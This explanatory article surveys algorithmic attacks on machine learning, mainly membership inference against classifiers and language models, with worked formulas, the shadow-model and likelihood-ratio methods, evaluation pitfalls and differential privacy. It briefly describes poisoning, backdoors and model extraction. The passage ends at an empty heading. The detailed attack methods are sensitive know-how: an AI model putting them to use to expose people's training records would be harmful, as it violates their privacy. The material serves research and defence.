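# Algorithmic attacks on machine learning models and training data, and the surveys that catalogued them

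## What an algorithmic attack on machine learning is

An algorithmic attack on machine learning works through a model's training data, inputs and outputs, and doesn't require a flaw in the software or hardware that runs the model. The attacker may send ordinary queries and study the answers, or add altered examples to the data before a model is trained on it. Researchers have used these methods to find out whose records were in a training set, recover text from it, copy models, and plant hidden misbehavior in models.

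*SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) defines algorithmic attacks as those that target weaknesses in the algorithm itself, wherever the model is deployed, and rely solely on inputs and outputs during training or use. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security.) The paper's examples are membership inference, model extraction and data poisoning. It distinguishes these from system attacks, which go through the surrounding software and hardware. An algorithmic attacker can use the query interface just as a paying customer would, so moving the model to another machine or patching its software doesn't remove the weakness.

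### How a model learns and answers

Suppose a hospital wants software to suggest diagnoses. It collects the records of past patients, each labeled with the doctors' final diagnosis, and uses them to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a record, it returns a probability, called a confidence score, for each diagnosis on its list, for example 0.90 for pneumonia, 0.07 for bronchitis and 0.03 for heart failure.

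Training means adjusting the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The most common loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write as

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the correct class)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.90, 1.61 when it gives it 0.20, and zero when it gives it 1. The training algorithm takes a small batch of records, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves it a small step that way. It then repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole dataset many times.

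Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the hospital runs the model on new patients. Machine learning researchers call this stage inference. (In "membership inference" the word has its everyday sense: the attacker is the one who infers something.)

A language model works in much the same way, except that its classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "the patient complained of chest", a model might give "pain" 0.85 and "tightness" 0.06. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The training loss is again a negative logarithm, this time of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

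The hospital needs the model to work on new patients, but training lowers the loss only on the records in the training set. A model overfits when it matches its training set so closely that it does worse on new data. Google's *Overfitting*, a page from its machine learning course, describes this as memorizing the training set and says the usual symptom is that the losses on training data and held-out data diverge. Large neural networks do this readily. Carlini and colleagues note that any sufficiently large network will eventually reach 100% accuracy on its training set, and they cite earlier work in which networks memorized datasets whose labels were entirely random, leaving no pattern to learn.

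Suppose two patients have nearly the same unusual symptoms, and both have sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Only the first patient's record is in the training set. An overfitted model might give sarcoidosis a probability of 0.99 for the first patient and 0.70 for the second. It gets both diagnoses right, so the difference doesn't affect its accuracy, but its losses are 0.01 and 0.36. An attacker who knows the correct diagnoses and can query the model for its probabilities can calculate these losses, which are evidence of whose record was in the training set.

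Careful training shrinks the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data, but does not close it. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier with standard measures against overfitting, and it was 92% accurate on new images and 8 percentage points more accurate on its training images. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) defines overfitting as a gap of more than 10 points, so this classifier would not count as overfitted.

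### The parts of a threat model

Whether an attack matters depends on who could carry it out and what they would gain. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) builds a threat model for machine learning around the attacker's goal and knowledge and the phase of the model's life in which the attack happens.

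They based their classification of attackers' goals on the three properties that computer security has traditionally tried to protect. An attack on confidentiality exposes the training data or the model, which in the hospital's case could mean patient records or parameters that were expensive to train. An attack on integrity makes the model give answers the attacker has chosen, such as labeling a scan that shows pneumonia as healthy. An attack on availability stops others from getting useful answers, for instance by corrupting so much of the training data that doctors have to abandon the tool. The last two categories overlap because, as Papernot and colleagues observe, attackers often use the same methods for both.

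An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can only query the model, to white-box access, where the attacker also sees the parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "white-box" more narrowly, for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and black-box access "gray-box". A black-box attacker who receives the full list of confidence scores learns far more per query than one who receives only the name of the most likely diagnosis.

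Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access as a way to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is also sometimes realistic. Papernot and colleagues pointed to models that companies compress and ship on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer them. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can obtain them. A white-box attacker still acts through the model's inputs and outputs, but can calculate which input to send, while a black-box attacker has to search for one.

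Attacks happen either during training or at inference. An attacker at training time needs some way to influence the data, which may be hard when the data comes from a hospital and much easier when a developer gathers it from the open internet. At inference time, the attacker may need only an account with access to the model.

### The attacks on one hospital's model

We can use the hospital's classifier to introduce nearly all the main attacks. The rest require a model that generates text, so suppose the hospital has also trained a language model on its clinical letters.

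Most of the attacks target confidentiality. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a patient's record uses the classifier's scores to decide whether that record was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, an example that Jebreel and colleagues use, membership reveals the diagnosis. The attacker can also test whether a letter or another piece of text was in the language model's training data. Training data extraction gets the language model to output an actual letter from its training set. In model inversion, the attacker uses the classifier's outputs to infer a sensitive detail about a patient, such as a genetic marker, or to reconstruct a typical input for some diagnosis.

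Two more attacks take the model instead of the data. In model extraction, a competitor queries the classifier and uses the answers to recover its parameters or reproduce its behavior. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it becomes an attack when the competitor collects the hospital classifier's answers in bulk, without permission, to train its own product.

The remaining attacks make the model err. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training records so that the finished classifier misses a disease. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, in which the classifier works normally except on scans that carry a particular mark, for which it returns whatever diagnosis the attacker chose. An adversarial example requires no access to training. The attacker changes a scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but the classifier misclassifies it.

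### Why the field needs surveys

Researchers developed these attacks largely separately. Papernot and colleagues found the work scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with little shared vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, trace membership inference to work on genomic data, where it was known as "tracing attacks". They also count more than 11,354 references on attacks of this kind on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. New attacks keep defeating old defenses because widely used machine learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Without such proofs, developers mostly adopt a defense because it appears to work.

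Computer security as a whole had faced this problem before. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, written for its 2011 meeting, explains that the community "seems to lose memory" of past work and produces too many incremental results. Leading conferences rewarded novelty, so researchers had little reason to write papers that organized existing work. The symposium, one of the field's main conferences, began accepting Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) papers in 2010 to encourage such work. Four other conferences have since followed, including one on trustworthy machine learning, according to the website *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*.

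A systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper has to do more than summarize. In their call for papers, the organizers of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy ask for an important new viewpoint on an established area, compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief, or a comprehensive new taxonomy. They may reject a survey without such insights before full review. Reviewers then judge the paper on its treatment of existing work, whether or not it contains new results. Evidence for or against long-held beliefs has been especially useful in the study of attacks on machine learning, because two papers can report success by largely unrelated measures.

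### Measuring whether an attack works

Membership inference shows the difficulty best. Nobody outside the hospital knows which records were in its training data, so, as *DIME* (2026), a paper on attacks against image-generating models, points out, researchers have to test an attack in a setting where they know the right answers. Suppose they try one on 10,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data:

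| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 480 | 9,520 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags (300 of 1,000, or 30%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags (180 of 9,000, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged records that are members (300 of 480, or 62.5%).

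The attack usually gives each record a score and flags the record as a member if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate or leaves them unchanged. The AUC is the area under the curve made by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold. It equals the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

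AUC is convenient because it averages over every false-positive rate, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Carlini and colleagues argue that this averaging also makes it misleading, because it includes rates too high for an attacker to use the results. They compare two attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, and the first attack's AUC is barely above 0.5, yet the first fully exposes some people while the second is practically useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

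They prefer these two rates to precision because the rates do not depend on how common members are, which an attacker often does not know. Precision depends on it heavily. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, had already objected that researchers usually tested attacks on pools made up half of members, and proposed a measure based on precision for pools where members are scarce. With *p* for the share of members in the pool, the formula is

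precision = (*p* × true-positive rate) / (*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

The precision of the same attack in the table changes with the share of records in the pool that are members. If half are members, precision rises to 94%. If one in a hundred is, it falls to 13%, which means that most of the people flagged as members were never in the training data.

Jebreel and colleagues therefore do not consider a low false-positive rate sufficient. If an attack's flags are often wrong, anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been in the data, so they count an attack as reliable only if its precision reaches 95% when one record in ten is a member. To meet that standard while still finding 300 of the 1,000 members, the attack in the table could wrongly flag at most 15 of the 9,000 non-members, compared with the 180 it flags now.

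## Membership inference against classifiers

A classifier's confidence scores contain evidence of which records it trained on, but a score of 0.97 could mean either that the record was in the training data or just that it is easy to classify. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had the attacker train other models on known records and use them to learn how a model's scores for its training records differ from its scores for other records.

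### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that Google and Amazon built for customers. A customer uploaded a dataset and the company's service trained a classifier on it. The customer could then send the classifier queries but could not download it or see what kind of model it was. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target model's training data.
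2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on samples of these records, in the same way as the target. With a commercial service, this means uploading the samples to the same service.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it trained on and labels the resulting lists of confidence scores "in". The attacker then queries it with an equal number of records it has never seen and labels those lists "out".
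4. The attacker trains another classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" lists from "out" lists. Each class gets its own attack model, because the scores for a pneumonia patient look different from the scores for a healthy one.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives the scores to the attack model, which returns a probability that the record was a member.

This works because models that the same service trains on similar data tend to behave alike. The first step is the hardest for an outsider, so Shokri and colleagues tried it with several kinds of data. In the most demanding version, the attacker has no data and uses the target model to generate some. The attacker starts with a random record, changes some of its values at random, and keeps the changes if the target's confidence in a chosen class goes up. Once the confidence is high enough, the record can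 go into the shadow models' training data. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average.

The best-known results come from retail data showing which of 600 products each shopper had bought. The target models were trained on 10,000 shoppers and sorted them into 100 purchasing styles. Shokri and colleagues report a median accuracy of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, but their detailed results show that these figures are precision. For the median purchasing style, 94% of the records that the attack flagged on Google's model were members, in a test pool where half the records were members. The attack also found nearly every member. With synthetic shadow data, they report 90% against Google's model. This is also precision, and the attack found only 53% of the members.

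They also attacked a Google model that predicted the main procedure in Texas hospital stays, and reported over 70% accuracy for the attack. Its precision was above 70% for half the procedures and 66% overall.

These models were badly overfitted. Google's retail model correctly classified 99.9% of its training records but only 66% of new ones. When Google's service trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the two accuracies were almost equal and the attack did no better than guessing. That model also had only two classes, which gives an attacker less information. Overfitting wasn't the only factor, since one Amazon model had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than Google's retail model but leaked less.

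Hiding the confidence scores helped only partly. When the researchers' own retail model returned only its top answer, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. The attack could still exploit the model's mistakes, which differed between members and non-members. Penalizing large parameters during training, a standard measure against overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. A heavier penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53% but lowered the model's to 63%.

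### The loss threshold

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that takes much less computation than shadow models and does almost as well by these measures. It needs one query and the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. The attacker uses that average to set a threshold and flags any record whose loss is below it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack's precision was 69%, against 72–74% for shadow models. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 87%, against more than 99%.

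Yeom and colleagues also worked out how leakage depends on overfitting. They measured an attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker guesses that every record the hospital's classifier gets right was in its training data. The true-positive rate is then the classifier's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data. If these are 99% and 85%, the advantage is 14 percentage points.

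The general result covers any loss that cannot exceed some maximum *B*. An attacker who calls each record a non-member with probability loss/*B* has

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / *B*

So a model that overfits always leaks some information about membership, but that information may be of little use. In the hospital example, the attacker wrongly flags 85% of the people who were not in the data.

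A model can also leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues show this with an attack by a dishonest supplier of training software. For each real training record, the software uses a secret key to generate extra records with arbitrary labels and adds them to the training set. Anyone with the key can later regenerate the extra records from a given person's record and check whether the model returns the arbitrary labels. Image classifiers they built this way revealed membership with very little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

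### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss threshold on an image classifier they had trained to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a pool where half the images were members, the attack was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where membership should be most certain, only 48% were members. Some images are so easy that any good model gives them a tiny loss, whether or not it trained on them. The attack could confidently identify only non-members, as none of the 1% of images with the highest losses were members.

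Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) deals with this by judging each record against its own history. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the record in question and half without, and collects each model's confidence *p* in the correct class. Raw confidences bunch up near 0 or 1, so the attacker rescales them:

score = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On this scale the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the scores from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. Fitting each curve requires estimating only a mean and a spread, and this approach let Carlini and colleagues match one earlier attack with 400 times fewer shadow models. Finally, the attacker queries the target and divides the height of the "in"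 curve by the height of the "out" curve at the target's score.

Suppose the hospital's classifier gives a patient's correct diagnosis a confidence of 0.99, which rescales to 4.6. The "in" curve for this patient has its center at 5 and the "out" curve at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score is 0.4 from the first center and 2.6 from the second, so

ratio = exp((2.6² − 0.4²) / 2) ≈ 27

A score of 4.6 is about 27 times as likely if the classifier trained on this patient as if it did not. For a patient with a textbook case, whose "out" curve is centered at 4.5, the same score gives a ratio of 0.93, which is practically no evidence either way. A loss threshold would treat the two patients identically.

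The test uses a ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. If the two curves are accurate, no other test that uses the same score can find more members at a given false-positive rate.

LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train new models for each batch of records. Carlini and colleagues also tested an offline version that uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train in advance. The attacker then estimates how often a non-member would score this high, which is about 0.5% of the time for the first patient above. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

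They then ran older attacks under the same conditions as LiRA, with 256 shadow models where an attack needed them:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with an attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

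LiRA is only slightly more accurate than the other attacks on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, it finds 28 times as many members as the shadow-model attack, and the loss threshold finds essentially none. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA finds 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

In the same experiments, overfitted models were generally more vulnerable, but some pairs of models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in how many members the attack found. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual or mislabeled images to the training set, these were much easier to detect than ordinary ones, presumably because a model can only match such an image to its label by having seen it.

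### Well-trained models and rare members

Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023) reviewed the published attacks in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought* and found that most had high reported success only against overfitted models. The exceptions needed inside knowledge of the model or its data, or had other serious limitations. LiRA, for instance, requires many shadow models that resemble the target.

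They then ran their own attacks on models that generalized well. First they varied the training method, with seven optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters) and a range of measures against overfitting. The attacks' accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Next they simulated a data breach in which the attacker obtains thousands of records, each labeled by whether it was in the training set. An attack model trained on these labels averaged 55.43% accuracy against an image classifier and reached 58% at best. More leaked records did not improve its accuracy, and deeper networks were no more vulnerable than shallow ones.

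This is good evidence that simple attacks fail against most records, but weaker evidence about the few that are most exposed. The tests measured only accuracy, which barely changes when an attack exposes a few people with certainty. The attack models also used only the confidence scores, not the correct class or the difficulty of each record. LiRA uses both, and reached 63.8% accuracy against a classifier with almost the same gap between training and test accuracy. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos acknowledge that good generalization doesn't stop every attack and that unusual records can remain vulnerable.

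A second criticism is that even a low false-positive rate gives poor precision when members are scarce. An attack with roughly LiRA's performance on CIFAR-10 finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. If 5,000 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 500 members and 5 non-members, a precision of 99%. If only 100 are members, it flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, a precision of about 50%. Precision falls much further for the early attacks: Shokri and colleagues' 94% precision against Google's retail model implies a false-positive rate of about 7%, so if one shopper in a hundred were a member, roughly seven of every eight flags would be wrong.

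*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues, 2026) considers this problem together with two others. One is that the models in earlier tests were overconfident about their training data, even when their accuracy looked good. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained as in the original LiRA experiments was 99.9% accurate on training images and 93.6% on new ones, but its average loss was 71 times higher on the new images. Adding stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images, reduced this ratio to 1.9 and slightly raised accuracy on new images. A third version, which started from a model already trained on a large general image collection, had a ratio of 1.4 and an accuracy of 97%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the first model's training images, 2.7% of the second's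 and 0.5% of the third's.

The other problem is where the attacker sets the threshold. Earlier evaluations chose it from the target model's scores on known members and non-members, a list that an outsider doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead took the threshold from the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On the second model the rate came out at 0.033% on average and varied widely. LiRA's average precision on CIFAR-10 was then:

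| Target model | Half are members | One in 10 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

In the first row, the overconfident model gets little protection from members being scarce or from the attacker using borrowed thresholds. Against the better-trained models, the attack was less reliable and found only about 0.2% of the members in the second row and 0.1% in the third. But precision depends on the version of LiRA. A version that uses the same spread for every record kept its precision at 80% in the second row when one candidate in 100 was a member.

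Jebreel and Sánchez also trained the models and ran the attack 12 times, changing only the random choices made in training. For any two runs, about half of the images flagged as vulnerable in either run were flagged in both. Of the 4,833 images flagged at least once, only 367 were flagged in all 12 runs. Rankings of images from most to least vulnerable were more stable. In their critical review of the field, Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using it to measure privacy may lead developers to give up accuracy unnecessarily.

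Nearly all of this evidence, for and against, comes from small photographs, but people usually worry about membership inference because of medical or financial records. In *SoK: Challenges in Tabular Membership Inference Attacks*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) consider tabular data underexplored and test several attacks and defenses on it. Jebreel and Sánchez did include the retail data, on which LiRA found 4.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That fell to 0.8% with stronger measures against overfitting.

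### Testing for the worst case

Unlike an outside attacker, a hospital checking its own model has the list of members and can set thresholds accurately. It wants to know whether anyone could expose a patient, including someone with better methods or more information than today's attackers. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that even LiRA's usual results are too reassuring for this purpose, because they describe a whole dataset rather than any particular person.

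They illustrate this with an absurd "defense" that publishes whether one specific person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. But in a dataset of 50,000 people, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most one in 50,000, so the defense passes the standard test, and it looks even safer as the dataset grows.

Real models show a milder version of the same pattern. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and measured LiRA's success on each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members across the dataset. For the most vulnerable image, it detected membership 99.9% of the time. The images at greatest risk were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labeled "truck" or a boat on land. In hospital data, the equivalent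 might be a patient with a rare combination of diseases.

Training 20,000 models is impractical for a routine check, so Aerni and colleagues propose planting "canaries", records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. With 500 mislabeled images as canaries, 64 models were enough to approximate the result for the most vulnerable image. They tested five defenses that lacked mathematical guarantees, adapting the attack and the canaries to each, and found that none gave effective protection and that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage about tenfold.

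One of those defenses, RelaxLoss, limits overfitting by keeping the training loss from falling too low. Its failure suggests that the training methods Jebreel and Sánchez recommend could protect most people and still leave a few exposed. Their results on repeated runs also matter to auditors, because a hospital that protected only the patients flagged in one test would miss others. Together, the two papers support using LiRA to test how badly a model can leak, but giving much less weight to an outsider's claim that a named person was in the training data.

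### Differential privacy

No test can rule out a stronger attack that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy can, because it limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. The training algorithm has to be random for this to work, so that the same data could produce many different models. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that *D* contains one extra record. The algorithm is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set *Y* of possible models

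P(training on *D* gives a model in *Y*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *Y*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε and δ are both zero, the record has no effect at all and the model can't learn anything from it. The term δ allows for a small probability of failure, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise the definition would permit an algorithm that picks one patient at random and publishes the file.

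The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let the extra record in *D* be a particular patient's, and let *Y* be all the models for which the attacker would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate for this patient, and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The derivation applies however the attacker decides, and to each patient separately, including the most exposed. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* that the guarantee holds even if the attacker already knows every other record in the dataset.

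With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find a member at most 0.27% of the time. If one candidate in 100 is a member, its precision can't exceed 2.7%. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows, because the limit on the true-positive rate is e^ε times the false-positive rate. At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, so at the same false-positive rate the limit is nearly 300%, which doesn't constrain the attack because a true-positive rate can't exceed 100%.

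Auditors also use the formula in reverse to check how private an algorithm really is. If an attack detects a record 99.9% of the time with 0.1% false positives, the ratio of the two rates is 999, so the algorithm's ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. At each training step, it computes how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking the changes limits the influence of unusual records, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both steps also make it harder for the model to learn, especially from rare cases.

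DP-SGD lowers accuracy considerably. Aerni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that on CIFAR-10, existing techniques could not combine high accuracy with even a moderate guarantee of ε = 8 or below. Getting above 91% accuracy required settings for which the provable ε exceeded 100 million. Yet they found that even with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee, DP-SGD protected the canaries better than all five other defenses at similar accuracy.

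## Membership inference against large language models

Membership inference tests whether a language model was trained on a certain text. An attacker might use it to look for patient letters, a novelist to investigate a suspected copyright violation, or a researcher to check whether a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found that early work was mostly about privacy, and that copyright and leaked benchmarks later became common motives. Most of the attacks need the probability the model gives each token of the text. Anyone can calculate these probabilities when the developer has published the model's parameters, and some commercial services return them.

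### Why language models are harder targets

The image classifiers in the previous section trained on tens of thousands of pictures, usually many times over. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and developers usually go through such data only about once during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. A single document, such as a letter, therefore has very little influence on the trained model.

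Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested both explanations. They attacked copies of Pythia, a family of open models, saved at different points in training. Success generally rose over the first few thousand steps, then declined as the models saw more text. On another set of models, trained for different numbers of passes over their data, the attacks improved steadily with each extra pass.

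Text also repeats itself far more than photographs do. Thousands of hospital letters contain some version of "the patient was discharged in stable condition". Duan and colleagues measured this repetition by checking whether each run of seven words in a non-member occurred anywhere in the training data. On average, 32.5% of these runs did for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for code from GitHub, so a non-member can consist largely of phrases that the model trained on. Conversely, when the researchers changed a few tokens in a member, the attacks classified it as a non-member with high confidence, although a slightly altered letter could still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

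The final obstacle is cost, because the likelihood ratio attack compares the target with many shadow models, and few researchers can afford to pretrain even one large language model.

### Scoring a text

The cheapest attack uses the model's average loss over the text's tokens and flags texts with a low loss. As with classifiers, this confuses members with texts that are simply easy to predict. A common correction is to subtract the loss of a reference model, a second language model that did not train on the text:

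score = loss under the target model − loss under the reference model

A lower score is stronger evidence of membership. Suppose an unusual letter has a loss of 2.1 under the hospital's model and 2.6 under the reference model, while a routine letter has a loss of 1.2 under both. The unusual letter scores −0.5 and the routine one 0, so the evidence of membership is stronger for the unusual letter, although the routine letter has the lower loss under the hospital's model and would have been chosen on loss alone.

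A suitable reference model is hard to find because it should have been trained on similar text but not the same text, and most developers collect the same public web pages. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly. Other attacks estimate a text's difficulty without a second model. One divides the model's loss on the text by the text's size after zlib compression, and another compares that loss with the loss on slightly altered copies.

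Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens. For example, a ten-token sentence might contain a surname and a drug dose that a model would normally give a probability of 0.01 each, while the other eight tokens get 0.8 each. If training on the sentence raises the probabilities of the two rare tokens to 0.05, the average loss falls from 1.10 to 0.78 over the whole sentence and from 4.6 to 3.0 over the least likely 20% of tokens.

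Duan and colleagues ran these five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and the non-members came from its randomly selected test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub. Across the whole Pile, the loss had an AUC of 0.513 against the largest model, and the reference comparison had 0.558. The GitHub result, which reached 0.717, is doubtful. Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and Meeus and colleagues found that the remaining GitHub files were unusual enough to tell apart from members just by counting words, with an AUC of 0.68.

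### How the early successes came apart

Earlier results had looked much better. Shi's team reported an AUC of 0.74 for Min-K% Prob against a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and 0.88 against GPT-3 on copyrighted books. Neither developer had published a random set of held-out texts, so the researchers had to guess which texts the models had not seen. For the LLaMA test they built WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages about events, with members from pages written before 2017 and non-members from pages written after the start of 2023.

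Anyone can tell from the dates that a model released in February 2023 cannot have trained on a passage about a tournament held that June. The model's loss on the passage is also likely to be high, because the passage describes events after the training data ended. An attack that only responds to the date will therefore appear to have detected membership.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well members could be identified without using any model. On WikiMIA, they flagged as a member every passage whose latest date fell before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published attack, which had access to a model, found 43.2%, and a classifier that used only word counts found 94.7%.

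Such "blind" methods beat the best reported attack on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined, including two built from image captions and old books. For one set of scientific papers, they guessed that any paper citing only work from before 2022 was a member. This rule found 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the published attack found 5.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%. These test sets therefore could not show whether an attack had detected traces of a model's training texts, though the results do not rule out that such traces exist.

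Meeus and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis. They counted at least ten new attacks in 2024, most of them tested on members and non-members that researchers had assembled after the model's release. Their own word-counting classifier could tell members from non-members in every such dataset they could obtain, with AUCs from 0.60 to above 0.99. One was a set of old books Meeus and other colleagues had made for an earlier attack. They had matched the books by original publication year, but the digital library had changed its standard opening and closing text over time. The classifier still reached an AUC of 0.89 without the first and last tenth of each book, partly because the books digitized later contained fewer outdated words. Studies of privacy protections and of methods for making models forget data had also used the flawed datasets.

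Meeus and colleagues considered four remedies:

- **Random test sets.** Researchers can use models whose developers set aside texts at random before training. Overlap remains a problem, and removing too much of it makes the non-members unusual again. On a mildly filtered version of the Pile without GitHub, neither the older attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing.
- **Planted sequences.** A developer can insert random, unique sequences into the training data and keep others from the same generator as non-members. In CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reference comparison reached an AUC of 0.54 for sequences repeated 10 times and 0.70 for those repeated 1,000 times. Such strange text may be easier to detect than ordinary writing.
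- **Fine-tuning.** Researchers can train an existing model further on a small, randomly chosen set of texts. This is affordable, but the results may not carry over to pretraining.
- **Texts from either side of the cutoff.** When no random set exists, researchers can compare texts from the last month of the training data with texts from the month after. This requires knowing the cutoff, and it doesn't remove every difference. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", a model released that March, or a tag used in submissions to one conference.

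### The likelihood ratio attack at scale

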